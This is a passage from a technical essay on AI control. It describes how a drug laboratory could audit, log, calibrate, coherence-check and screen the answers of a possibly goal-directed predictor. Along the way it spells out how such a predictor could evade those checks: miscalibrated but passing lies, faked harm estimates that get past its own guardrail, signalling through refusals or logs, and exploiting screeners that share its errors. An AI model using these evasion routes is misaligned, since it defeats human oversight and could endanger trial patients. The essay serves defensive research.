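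This argument is better because it doesn't treat the errors as separate events. But it holds only if every direction is about equally likely, and a harmful rule's direction may be more likely than others if the network can express that rule in a few weights.

The large number of errors is more useful to the control leg. If the laboratory examines a random one in 1,000 of the guardrail's judgements, the chance that its sample misses all 10,000 errors is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because the laboratory makes the random choices itself. The examiners still need a complete log to sample from, and they have to recognise the errors in their sample.

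### What the log should contain

The program that releases the answers should write the log, since it handles every answer and the predictor can't alter it. Each entry needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct what happened:

| Field | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Question and full context, exactly as sent | Rerun the question and look for clues about earlier ones |
| Fingerprints of the weights and the scaffold | Confirm that the safety case covers this version |
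| Answer before and after rounding | See how much the scaffold changed |
| Guardrail's estimate and decision | Add up the estimated risk and count refusals |
| User, project and time | Find related questions |
| Decisions that relied on the answer | Trace how the answer could have caused harm |
| Later test results | Mark the answer as confirmed or false |

The patent *Auditing compliance with a hippocratic database* describes how an auditor can return a database to an earlier state and rerun a logged query to find out what it revealed. This is simple for a stateless predictor, because the same weights and the same question give the same answer. An auditor can also change one irrelevant detail, such as the name of the company that owns a compound, and see whether the answer changes.

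To make tampering evident, each log entry can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recompute every later fingerprint. If the laboratory sends the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation every evening, auditors can detect even a complete rewrite, because the new fingerprints won't match the ones already sent. Fingerprints don't reveal answers that were never logged, so auditors should also compare the number of entries with the number of answers users received.

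The people who read the log shouldn't use the predictor for their own work or depend on the success of projects that use it. A copy of the predictor is a poor substitute for these readers because it might follow the same hidden rule. The log should also stay out of future training data, where a later version could pick up messages from an earlier one.

Grouping the log entries in different ways will reveal different problems. Grouping by topic could show that the predictor tends to favour one chemical family. Grouping by user might show that someone's small questions over a month add up to one the laboratory would have refused. For the liver-injury claim, the most important grouping is by decision, because three chemists may each have received a reassuring answer about the same compound without knowing about the other two answers.

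### What database auditors learned

People who manage confidential databases face a similar problem. Someone who asks for the total salary of ten employees, and then for the total of nine of them, can subtract to find the salary of the tenth. Query auditing checks whether an answer would reveal a secret when combined with earlier answers. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* distinguishes offline auditing, which detects a breach after the fact, from online auditing, which checks each question before answering it.

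In online auditing, a refusal can itself reveal the protected data. In one of Shmatikov's examples, a user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. The auditor refuses. The answer would have revealed an individual value only if all three numbers were 5, so the user now knows all of them. A "simulatable" auditor avoids this by deciding whether to refuse using only the questions and the earlier answers, so the user could have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it.

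The guardrail is also vulnerable because it relies on the predictor's own estimate of harm. The predictor can therefore choose which questions go unanswered, and could use refusals to send a signal or to obstruct research that conflicts with its goal. A rule in the scaffold that rejects certain kinds of question before they reach the predictor removes that choice for those questions. The log should record every refusal, because patterns in refusals may matter as much as patterns in answers.

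Work on databases also shows how difficult a complete audit can be. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) points out that an attacker can scatter harmful queries among innocent ones, and that finding the harmful ones is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that differently worded queries may ask for the same thing, and that if the query language is rich enough, no program can always tell whether they do. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008), in *Auditing SQL Queries*, therefore consider several definitions of a suspicious batch of queries, with stronger detection requiring more computing. Limits on each user are easy to apply, but *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) warns that users can evade them by colluding.

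Experts may also disagree about what a set of answers revealed. Researchers at the US Census Bureau claimed that someone could use the published tables of the 2010 census and an outside file of names to identify 179 million people. Muralidhar (2022) replied in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each matching different names to the records. Staff at a laboratory could similarly disagree about whether a year of slightly optimistic answers amounted to steering.

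### Cumulative budgets

Differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to a database's answers, gives every answer a measurable cost. The cost ε limits how much a change to one person's record can shift the log-probability of any answer. Composition theorems then give the total cost of many answers. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, set out two of them. Under basic composition the costs simply add, so 100 answers at 0.1 each cost 10. Advanced composition accepts a small probability δ that the bound fails, and gives a total for k answers of

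ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

With δ at one in a million, the privacy loss bound for the same 100 answers is 6.3. The reduction relative to simple addition grows with the number of answers. For 10,000 answers at 0.01 each, the bound is also about 6.3, while simple addition gives 100.

A laboratory shouldn't claim this saving for a predictor. The saving arises because the noise makes some answers reveal less than their limit and lets others partly cancel out, but a goal-directed predictor can push every answer in the same direction. Simply adding the limits is also easier when nobody knows in advance how many questions there will be. Rogers and colleagues prove that the sum remains a valid bound even if the analyst decides along the way how many questions to ask and what limit to set for each. Using the advanced formula this way can give a false bound, though they and *Fully Adaptive Composition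 in Differential Privacy* (2022) construct more careful rules whose bounds come close to the formula's.

Rogers and colleagues also distinguish a filter, which stops the answers before the total exceeds a budget, from an odometer, which shows the total so far. A laboratory could use both, so that chemists can see the limit approaching early enough to save their remaining questions for the most important decisions.

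Budgets that reset need particular care because the total they permit can keep growing for as long as the system is used. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that Apple limited the privacy loss from each piece of data to 1 or 2, but allowed up to 16 a day across four applications and renewed the allowance daily. A laboratory that allowed the log-odds of harm to increase by 0.7 every month would allow an increase of 8.4 in a year, enough to multiply the odds by about 4,400.

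The comparison with privacy fails in a more basic way, because a database owner suspects the people who ask questions, while a laboratory suspects the system that answers them. The database owner adds the noise and can prove that the privacy loss from each answer stays within ε, whatever the user already knows. The laboratory's only estimate of the harm from each answer may come from the system it suspects. The budget for the control leg should therefore count something that people can observe. For example, a laboratory might rule that no decision to start a trial may rest on more than five untested answers.

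Unlike the database owner, who cannot take back a leaked secret, the laboratory can use a toxicity test to settle whether an answer was true. After a reliable test, the trial decision no longer depends on the answer, so the laboratory can subtract it from the total. The budget then limits how many unchecked answers people are relying on at any time, and chemists can keep asking questions as long as the testing keeps up.

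### What separation and logging cost

Users will miss memory across sessions, which *PromptPET* (2026) describes as common in general-purpose chatbots and other AI agents, some of which let users move their stored history from one application to another. Memory may matter even more in research. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, calls historical context vital for continuity because each cycle of work builds on the last. *Position* (2025) warns that without this context, a model won't recall earlier commitments unless the user supplies them again, and may contradict itself.

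A chemist can recover some of this by restating the background in each question. Measured results are the safest background to include, since they are true regardless of any goals the predictor has. The predictor's own earlier answers are the riskiest, because they could carry a message from one copy to the next. But a chemist who can't say "explain your second reason" still loses one of the most natural ways to understand an answer and one of the best ways to expose a bad one. One compromise is to allow follow-up questions within a short session and treat the whole session as a single answer when calculating its capacity and risk.

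A single laboratory can easily store its log. At 1 megabyte per answer, including the explainer's statements, 1,000 answers a day take up 365 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. A guardrail that checked 100 million chatbot replies a day would need a terabyte of storage a day, even at 10 kilobytes per reply. Reading the log is a bigger burden for the laboratory than storing it. At two minutes per answer, 1,000 answers take 33 hours to read, which is more than four people can do in a working day.

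The risk to privacy may be the hardest to reduce. The log contains unpublished compounds, employees' mistakes and perhaps patients' records, and every independent reader is another person who could leak them. Replacing names with codes, and keeping the key elsewhere, lets auditors group entries by user without knowing who the users are. Deleting old entries would protect people better, but the liver-injury claim covers trials until the end of 2032. If an injury occurs that year, investigators will need the answers from 2027.

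## Checking predictions against outcomes and against each other

As test results come in, the laboratory can check the predictor's logged answers against them. A single surprise proves little, because a compound with a 0.1 chance of being toxic will turn out toxic one time in ten, so the laboratory has to compare many forecasts with many outcomes. Even before any results arrive, it can check whether the answers contradict one another.

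### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it rates at 0.3 happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, the laboratory groups forecasts by their stated probability and finds the share of each group that came true. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, combine the groups into one score:

C = Σ (ρ_p − p)² × n_p / t

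Here n_p is the number of forecasts of p, ρ_p is the share of them that came true, and t is the total number of forecasts. Suppose the predictor gives 60 compounds a 0.2 probability of being toxic and another 40 a 0.7 probability, and tests find that 18 of the 60 and 28 of the 40 are toxic. The share of toxic compounds in the second group is 0.7, exactly as forecast. In the first group it is 0.3 instead of 0.2, so the score is 0.1² × 0.6 = 0.006. A perfect score is 0.

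Large errors are easy to see this way. Foster and Vohra cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

But a forecaster can be calibrated and still give little information. Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another predicts a 50% chance of rain every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25.

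A goal-directed predictor could hide what it knows and still be well calibrated. Suppose its honest estimate of the probability of toxicity is 0.9 for 100 compounds and 0.1 for another 100, but it reports 0.5 for all of them. About half turn out toxic, so the reports are well calibrated, but the laboratory can't tell from them which compounds are likely to be safe. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, worsens from 0.09 to 0.25. However, when the score is used only for monitoring, it doesn't reward the predictor for honesty, and a laboratory that doesn't know 0.09 was achievable may conclude from 0.25 that toxicity is hard to predict.

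### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose the predictor reports 0.50 for a group of compounds whose true rate is 0.55. The laboratory wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the forecasts are in fact calibrated. The number of resolved forecasts it needs is

(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

The same formula gives approximate numbers for other errors:

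| Stated probability | True rate | Resolved forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 190 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 780 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 4,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 980 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 9,900 |

The last two rows matter most for safety, because a predictor that reports every small risk of serious harm as half its true size could do a lot of damage before anyone had seen enough cases to notice.

Each number is for one group of forecasts, so a laboratory with ten groups needs ten times as many results. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each group, it has about a 40% chance of at least one. The formula also assumes that outcomes are independent. Chemically similar compounds tend to fail together, so 780 results from three chemical families provide less information than 780 from a hundred families.

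The laboratory should also choose at random which forecasts to test, so that it checks low scores as well as high ones. Some of the testing budget will then go to compounds the predictor scored low instead of to more promising ones. Even a random sample can include only forecasts whose outcomes will be known soon. A binding test takes days, but an injury in a clinical trial may take years to appear.

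### Probabilities that a bettor could exploit

Coherence checks need no outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten rules that any consistent set of probabilities must satisfy. Five of them are enough to show the idea, here with invented answers from the drug laboratory:

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Toxic" and "not toxic" add up to 1 | 0.30 and 0.60 |
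| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one claim get the same probability | 0.30 and 0.45 |
| Conjunction | "Binds and is toxic" is no more likely than "binds" | 0.50 and 0.40 |
| Conditional | P(binds) × P(toxic if it binds) = P(binds and is toxic) | 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30 |
| Expected evidence | P(binds) is the weighted average over "clumps" and "doesn't clump" | 0.65 directly, 0.50 as an average |

The last row is the gap between the quick and slow estimates in the chemist's first question to the predictor.

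A bettor could make money from any of these contradictions. Suppose the predictor gives these three probabilities for one compound:

- It binds: 0.60.
- It binds and is toxic: 0.25.
- It binds and isn't toxic: 0.45.

The second and third probabilities should add up to the first, which is 0.60, but they add up to 0.70. A bettor can profit from this if each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 when its statement is true. The bettor buys the first ticket for $0.60 and sells the other two for a total of $0.70. If the compound binds, the bettor collects $1 on the first ticket and pays out $1 on one of the others. If it doesn't bind, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps $0.10.

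A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes measuring incoherence by the size of the best Dutch book, so that small inconsistencies count for less than large ones. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate this size as the guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In the example, a third of a dollar on each ticket guarantees a profit of about $0.033. They show that this profit also equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. The three answers would be coherent if each moved by 0.033, to 0.633, 0.217 and 0.417.

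The related questions should go to separate fresh copies of the predictor. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence within a single chat as a weaker requirement than coherence across independent sessions. Andrews and Sarkar found that one model's incoherence almost vanished when it received all 14 related questions in one prompt. A goal-directed predictor that sees the questions together can make its false answers consistent.

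These checks are cheap. Most need only one to three extra questions per answer, and nobody has to act on the replies.

### How coherent language models have been

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for errors in systems whose answers people cannot verify. They put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to two OpenAI models of the time. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong:

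| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and totals that can only move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple checks but only slightly better on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question, its rate of strong negation failures fell to 2.9%, but its rate of paraphrase failures rose to 17.3%.

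Researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. Rotating a board without pawns should not change who is winning. In 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in only 0.09% of cases. An algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A laboratory with a very capable predictor may also need to search for contradictions, since random questions will rarely reveal them.

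In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested newer models, counting a violation when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Models with more consistent answers were often more accurate. On those questions, the correlation between a model's violations of the conditional rule and its Brier score was 0.92. The negation check was a much less reliable guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another.

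They also built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It improved on the checks it corrected for, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy, so a laboratory should keep some checks out of training. It should also use several kinds of check, because a forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks but fails the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

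In 2026, Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models to questions about stock returns. They measured incoherence by the guaranteed profit per dollar from betting against a model's contradictory answers. This profit varied about a hundredfold, from $0.002 to $0.199, while Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Even an irrelevant remark, such as the user's phone battery being at 70%, made the most coherent model contradict itself more. Chance explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions.

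Andrews and Sarkar could run the same check on returns two, five and ten years ahead. This is the check's main appeal for a laboratory whose questions take a long time to resolve. But they point out that coherent predictions aren't necessarily accurate. For example, a forecaster could be perfectly coherent while being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

Since models without any known hidden goal contradict themselves this often, one contradiction is weak evidence of deception. A laboratory can measure the usual rate of contradiction for each type of question and investigate topics where the rate is unusually high. It should use the original answers for this, because software can now make them more consistent afterwards. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small model to reconcile related forecasts from GPT-5.1 by reading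 the reasoning behind them. It cut three measures of inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. That helps users, but it would also remove contradictions that might have exposed a false answer.

### Lies too rare to sample

Suppose the predictor lies on one query in 10,000, and the laboratory checks 1,000 random answers so well that it recognises any lie among them. The chance that it finds one is

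1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

If one answer in 10,000 is a lie, the laboratory would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one, or about 60,000 if each check recognised a lie only half the time. If 1,000 checks find no lies, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of answers are lies. At 1,000 answers a day, that could still mean almost three lies a day.

The calculation also assumes that lies are spread evenly over the questions. A predictor with a goal has more reason to lie when the answer matters to that goal and nobody will find out. If a company drops a good compound because of a false toxicity estimate, no trial will show that the compound was safe. No number of random checks on questions that resolve will catch this kind of lie.

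The laboratory can do better by checking the answers that matter most. If only 20 of a day's 1,000 answers affect which compounds go into trials, checking all 20 protects patients better than checking 100 at random. A random sample still helps find problems that nobody anticipated. The laboratory should draw it after the answers are in the log, so that nothing in a question can reveal that someone will check the answer. Some important answers will be impossible to test, and for those the laboratory can only check coherence or ask experts.

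### Passing a test without knowing anything

Economists and statisticians have studied the related problem of whether a test can tell an expert from a bluffer. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a bluffer can always pass the calibration test. A forecaster who knows nothing about weather can look at past forecasts and outcomes, then pick the next forecast partly at random. In the long run, the forecasts become calibrated whatever the weather. The forecaster needs the randomness because an opponent who knew each forecast in advance could ruin the calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

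Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey explains the proof as a game between the forecaster and Nature, in which the forecaster tries to keep the calibration score low. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, the forecaster could work out each day's probability of rain, round it to one of a fixed list of values, and be almost perfectly calibrated. The minimax theorem shows that neither player in such a game gains by moving second when both may randomise. So the forecaster must have a randomised strategy that does about as well without knowing Nature's.

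In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to far more tests. As Foster and Vohra present it, his theorem applies to any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes and is likely to pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. If such a test passes that forecaster with a probability of at least 95%, a forecaster who knows the test but not the true probabilities can also pass it with a probability of at least 95%, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

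A one-day test shows why. Someone who truthfully forecasts a 30% chance of rain must pass whether or not it rains, because either outcome is quite likely. So the test has to pass almost everyone. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the bluffer can treat it as a random choice among known tests.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, found a way around the theorem. Their forecaster must state in advance a complete theory, which gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history, so the test can also use what the theory implies about histories that never happen. A true theory passes with probability 1, while every strategy for bluffing fails on some sequences of outcomes. But they note that for any finite list of ways the world might work, a bluffer can still be almost sure of passing under all of them.

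Another exception, which may suit a drug laboratory better, applies when the order of the outcomes carries no information. For this case, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, construct a test that needs only the forecasts actually made and that a bluffer cannot be sure of passing. A laboratory can come close to meeting this condition by testing compounds in random order, although the theorem doesn't cover compounds whose structures differ in ways the forecaster can see.

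The bluffing strategies are a small threat here because they depend on seeing earlier outcomes, and a predictor without memory sees none unless the scaffold supplies them. The predictor also isn't ignorant, and the laboratory's main concern is that it knows the answers and misreports some of them. The theorems don't address this case. Such a forecaster has an easier task than a bluffer, since it can pass by answering honestly on everything the test covers and still lie elsewhere.

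The predictor can even lie about some compounds and still probably pass the test. Suppose it rates 780 compounds at 0.5, and 39 of them are certain to be toxic. The expected share of toxic compounds rises only to 0.525, and the test described earlier has less than a 30% chance of detecting the difference. If the predictor also places 39 certainly safe compounds in the group, the expected share returns to 0.5, leaving no error for the calibration check to detect.

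*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) screens forecasters by whether they accept a contract whose payment depends on the outcome, rather than by whether they pass a test. It belongs to a line of work on contracts that informed forecasters would accept and bluffers would refuse. Like the reward rules for oracles, such a contract works only on a forecaster that cares about the payment, so control measures can't rely on it.

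### Setting one forecaster against another

A laboratory with a second forecaster avoids some of the limits on testing. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration method, which groups cases by what all the forecasters predicted, then checks each forecaster's calibration within those groups.

Suppose an honest second model rates half of the 200 compounds at 0.9 and half at 0.1, while the first predictor reported 0.5 for all of them. Among the compounds rated 0.5 by the first and 0.9 by the second, about 90% turn out to be toxic, so the first predictor is badly wrong on that group. An ordinary calibration check missed this because the first predictor's errors on the two groups cancelled out.

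A likelihood ratio distinguishes between the forecasters even sooner. It compares the probabilities they assigned to the observed results. Suppose the first model gave each of ten compounds a 0.5 probability of being toxic, the second gave each 0.9, and nine turn out toxic. The first model's probability for these results is 0.5¹⁰ and the second's is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, so the evidence favours the second by about 40 to 1.

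Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities always passes cross-calibration, whatever the others do. If such a forecaster takes part, one who only pretends to know the probabilities can pass only in a set of possible worlds that is small in a topological sense, as *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) also explains. Such a set can still have a high probability, so the result doesn't show that the pretender is unlikely to pass. The proof also assumes an endless series of forecasts.

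The main limitation for a laboratory is that it needs an informed second forecaster. Comparing forecasts can expose knowledge that the predictor withholds only if the other forecaster has that knowledge and reports it. Human toxicologists can fill this role as long as they are at least as good as the predictor on the questions that matter. A different AI model may be better informed than they are, but it could share the predictor's blind spots or goals.

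### Whether deception would raise the training loss

Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect less deception than these limits allow. The training loss penalises contradictions between related statements as well as false answers. A predictor that lies about a compound's toxicity must also lie about paraphrases of the claim, what it implies and what it rules out, or contradict itself. Both raise the loss. The explainer makes lying harder still, because the predictor must also assign consistent probabilities to the statements that support an answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many such lies, which is part of their case that dangerous predictors are rare.

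This argument is weaker when the lie affects fewer questions. If the predictor shifts one answer in 10,000 by 0.4, the average squared error rises by 0.16 / 10,000 = 0.000016. That is less than a fiftieth of the error added by rounding every answer to tenths, and too small to notice in the overall loss. Reserving a minimum share of training for safety-related questions makes lying about them increase the loss more, but Bengio and colleagues concede that predictors with the same loss can still have localised errors. Their guarantee of caution also applies only to typical queries, so a predictor can be overconfident on rare ones.

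After training, the laboratory can look for the same contradictions in the part of the network's knowledge where a lie would do most harm. Suppose the predictor reports a toxicity of 0.05 for 20 compounds when its honest estimate is 0.6. It also states that toxic compounds fail a certain cell test 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. To stay coherent, it must now predict that each compound will fail the test with probability

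0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

The honest figure is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the honest estimates are right, the laboratory will see about 12 failures in 20 tests, not the 3 or so that the predictor's answers imply. The coherence check has turned a claim about patients, which might take years to resolve, into one the laboratory can test this week.

The predictor could try to hide the lie by predicting the test results correctly and changing the other figures. But to keep its toxicity estimate at 0.05, it would have to claim that about 56% of safe compounds fail the test, which the laboratory's past results would contradict. If it gave correct figures for both the test results and the test's error rates, the false toxicity estimate would break the expected-evidence rule.

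Bengio and colleagues suggest related experiments for checking whether a predictor understands its questions, such as translating a statement or comparing "this compound binds" with "the authors wrote that this compound binds". A laboratory could also run these on its most important questions. Passing them is weaker evidence if training already penalised the same kinds of contradiction, because the predictor may have learned to pass them without becoming more honest.

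Some lies would escape both kinds of check. Suppose a compound causes a rare injury that appears after ten years, and no quick test gives evidence about it. The predictor can give a false probability of injury, a matching false probability of no injury, and a consistent set of false reasons. Because these answers are consistent, the bettor could not guarantee a profit, and the laboratory would have no outcome to compare with the forecast until patients had taken the drug for a decade.

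## Screening answers for harm before release

Outcomes expose a false answer only after people have received it. The guardrail acts earlier, while the scaffold still holds the answer.

### One release, step by step

In the Scientist AI design, people first name a harm H, such as a serious liver injury in one of the company's trials by the end of 2032. Before each release, the predictor estimates the probability of H twice, once supposing that the scaffold releases the answer and once supposing that it withholds it. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the guardrail computes

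Δ = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

If Δ is at least α, the scaffold returns "no prediction" instead of the number. Bengio and colleagues recommend a cautious α because the two estimates may contain errors.

Suppose α is 0.1, and the company's other trials carry a 2% chance of such an injury whatever the predictor says. A chemist asks whether a new compound is toxic to the liver, and the predictor's honest answer is 0.05. If the chemist sees that figure, the company will skip its usual toxicity test, and a toxic compound that enters a trial has a 10% chance of seriously injuring someone. If the chemist gets no answer, the company will run the test, which catches nine toxic compounds in ten. Adding the risks gives approximately:

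- Released: 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.025
- Withheld: 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0205

Δ is about 0.20, so the scaffold withholds the answer. If the predictor is well calibrated, 19 out of 20 compounds with this score are safe, and for those 19 the refusal is a false alarm that costs the company a test. The rule is still working as intended, because nobody knows in advance which compound is the unsafe one.

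The wording of H may be ambiguous. For example, "serious injury" could mean a hospital admission or only an abnormal blood test. In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper, the guardrail considers every plausible reading and estimates the chance that an output violates at least one of them. This is cautious, but vague wording produces more refusals.

### A predictor that judges its own answers

The same network supplies the answer and both estimates of harm. Suppose the predictor has the goal of getting this compound into a trial. Its honest estimate of toxicity is 0.6, but it reports 0.01. It then gives matching harm estimates of 0.021 if the scaffold releases the answer and 0.0201 if it doesn't, so Δ is 0.04 and the scaffold releases the answer. With the honest toxicity estimate, the harm estimates would have been 0.08 and 0.026, giving a Δ of 1.18. The guardrail passes the false report even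 though it would block an honest toxicity estimate as low as 0.05. A coherence check would also miss the false report, because the false harm estimates follow arithmetically from the false toxicity estimate.

This is the guardrail's central weakness as a control. The guardrail can still stop honest answers that would do harm, and harm that a goal-directed predictor has no reason to conceal, but it gives little protection against harm resulting from the predictor's goal.

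Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, in this case false estimates of harm. They add that a hidden planner would either show up in the explanations that people can audit or produce a pattern of errors that training penalises.

The reply concerns how likely training is to produce such a predictor, so it belongs with the argument that the predictor has no goals. It also doesn't fit the liver example well, since a single false number was enough to cause harm there.

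The 2025 paper suggests having a second instance of Scientist AI judge whether releasing the first one's answer would do harm. If both instances run on the same weights, they have the same goals and the second adds no control over the first, so the screener has to be a different system to be useful.

### Other screeners

An earlier or weaker model is the easiest substitute to obtain, since the laboratory probably has one already. It is less likely to be capable of elaborate deception, but also less likely to recognise a subtle hazard. It may also judge the predictor's answers too leniently. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models scoring one another's answers favour models that behave like themselves. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and the relationship remained significant after controlling for accuracy. An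 earlier version of the same predictor would probably be among the most similar models available.

A screener trained separately from the predictor, on different data, should share fewer of its faults. For example, a laboratory could train the predictor on published papers and the screener on the laboratory's own test results. This is expensive, and the screener will have little information about hazards that appear only in the papers.

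Fixed rules written in ordinary code don't depend on any model's honesty. For example, a rule might forbid releasing a toxicity estimate below 0.1 for an untested compound. This rule would have blocked the false estimate of 0.01, whatever goals the predictor had. But it would also block every accurate low estimate for a new compound, which is where chemists most want one. A rule also covers only the dangers its programmers foresaw, so this one would miss a compound that is harmless alone but toxic in combination with a common painkiller.

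### How often different models make the same mistake

A second model helps only where it doesn't repeat the first one's errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

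p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, 5% get past both, ten times as many.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims. When they read the models' verdicts from internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why the gain is small. At error rates of 10% and 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint acceptance from 2.9% to 2.2%, while halving both error rates at the old correlation would cut it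 to 1.3%. A laboratory should therefore choose a screener more for how accurately it judges toxicity than for which company made it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. When more accurate models were wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies.

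*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the measurement closest to a harm estimate. Spiro gave 568 resolved forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with what Spiro gives as the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of this correlation arises because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under that definition, two forecasters who both say 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors, though neither has made a mistake. The models' shared bias is easier to interpret. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so guardrails built from them might tend to raise false alarms.

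Taking a vote among several models sounds like a remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried it with nine models from seven families on three sets of questions about what one sentence implies about another or which explanation is likelier. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) did the same with 15 models on legal questions. In three of the four comparisons, the best single model beat the vote clearly:

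| Questions | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |

If the errors of k voters have an average correlation φ, the voters are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. On the first set of questions φ was 0.391, so Kohli's nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. A model counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so some of these questions may just be ambiguous.

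That doubt is weaker in mathematics. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. That is more than twice the number expected from the correlations between pairs of models. A few of the 17 might be errors in the answer key, but where every model was really wrong, no vote among them could have produced the right answer.

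A laboratory could let any one screener block an answer instead of requiring a majority vote. This would let fewer harmful answers through but block more harmless ones. Three screeners that each block 9% of harmless answers would together block about 25% if their false alarms were independent.

All these figures measure unintentional errors. If a goal-directed predictor can foresee which questions a screener judges poorly, it can confine its false answers to those questions. The average overlap between two models' errors is then of little use for estimating how many false answers the screener will catch.

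### A guard as capable as what it guards

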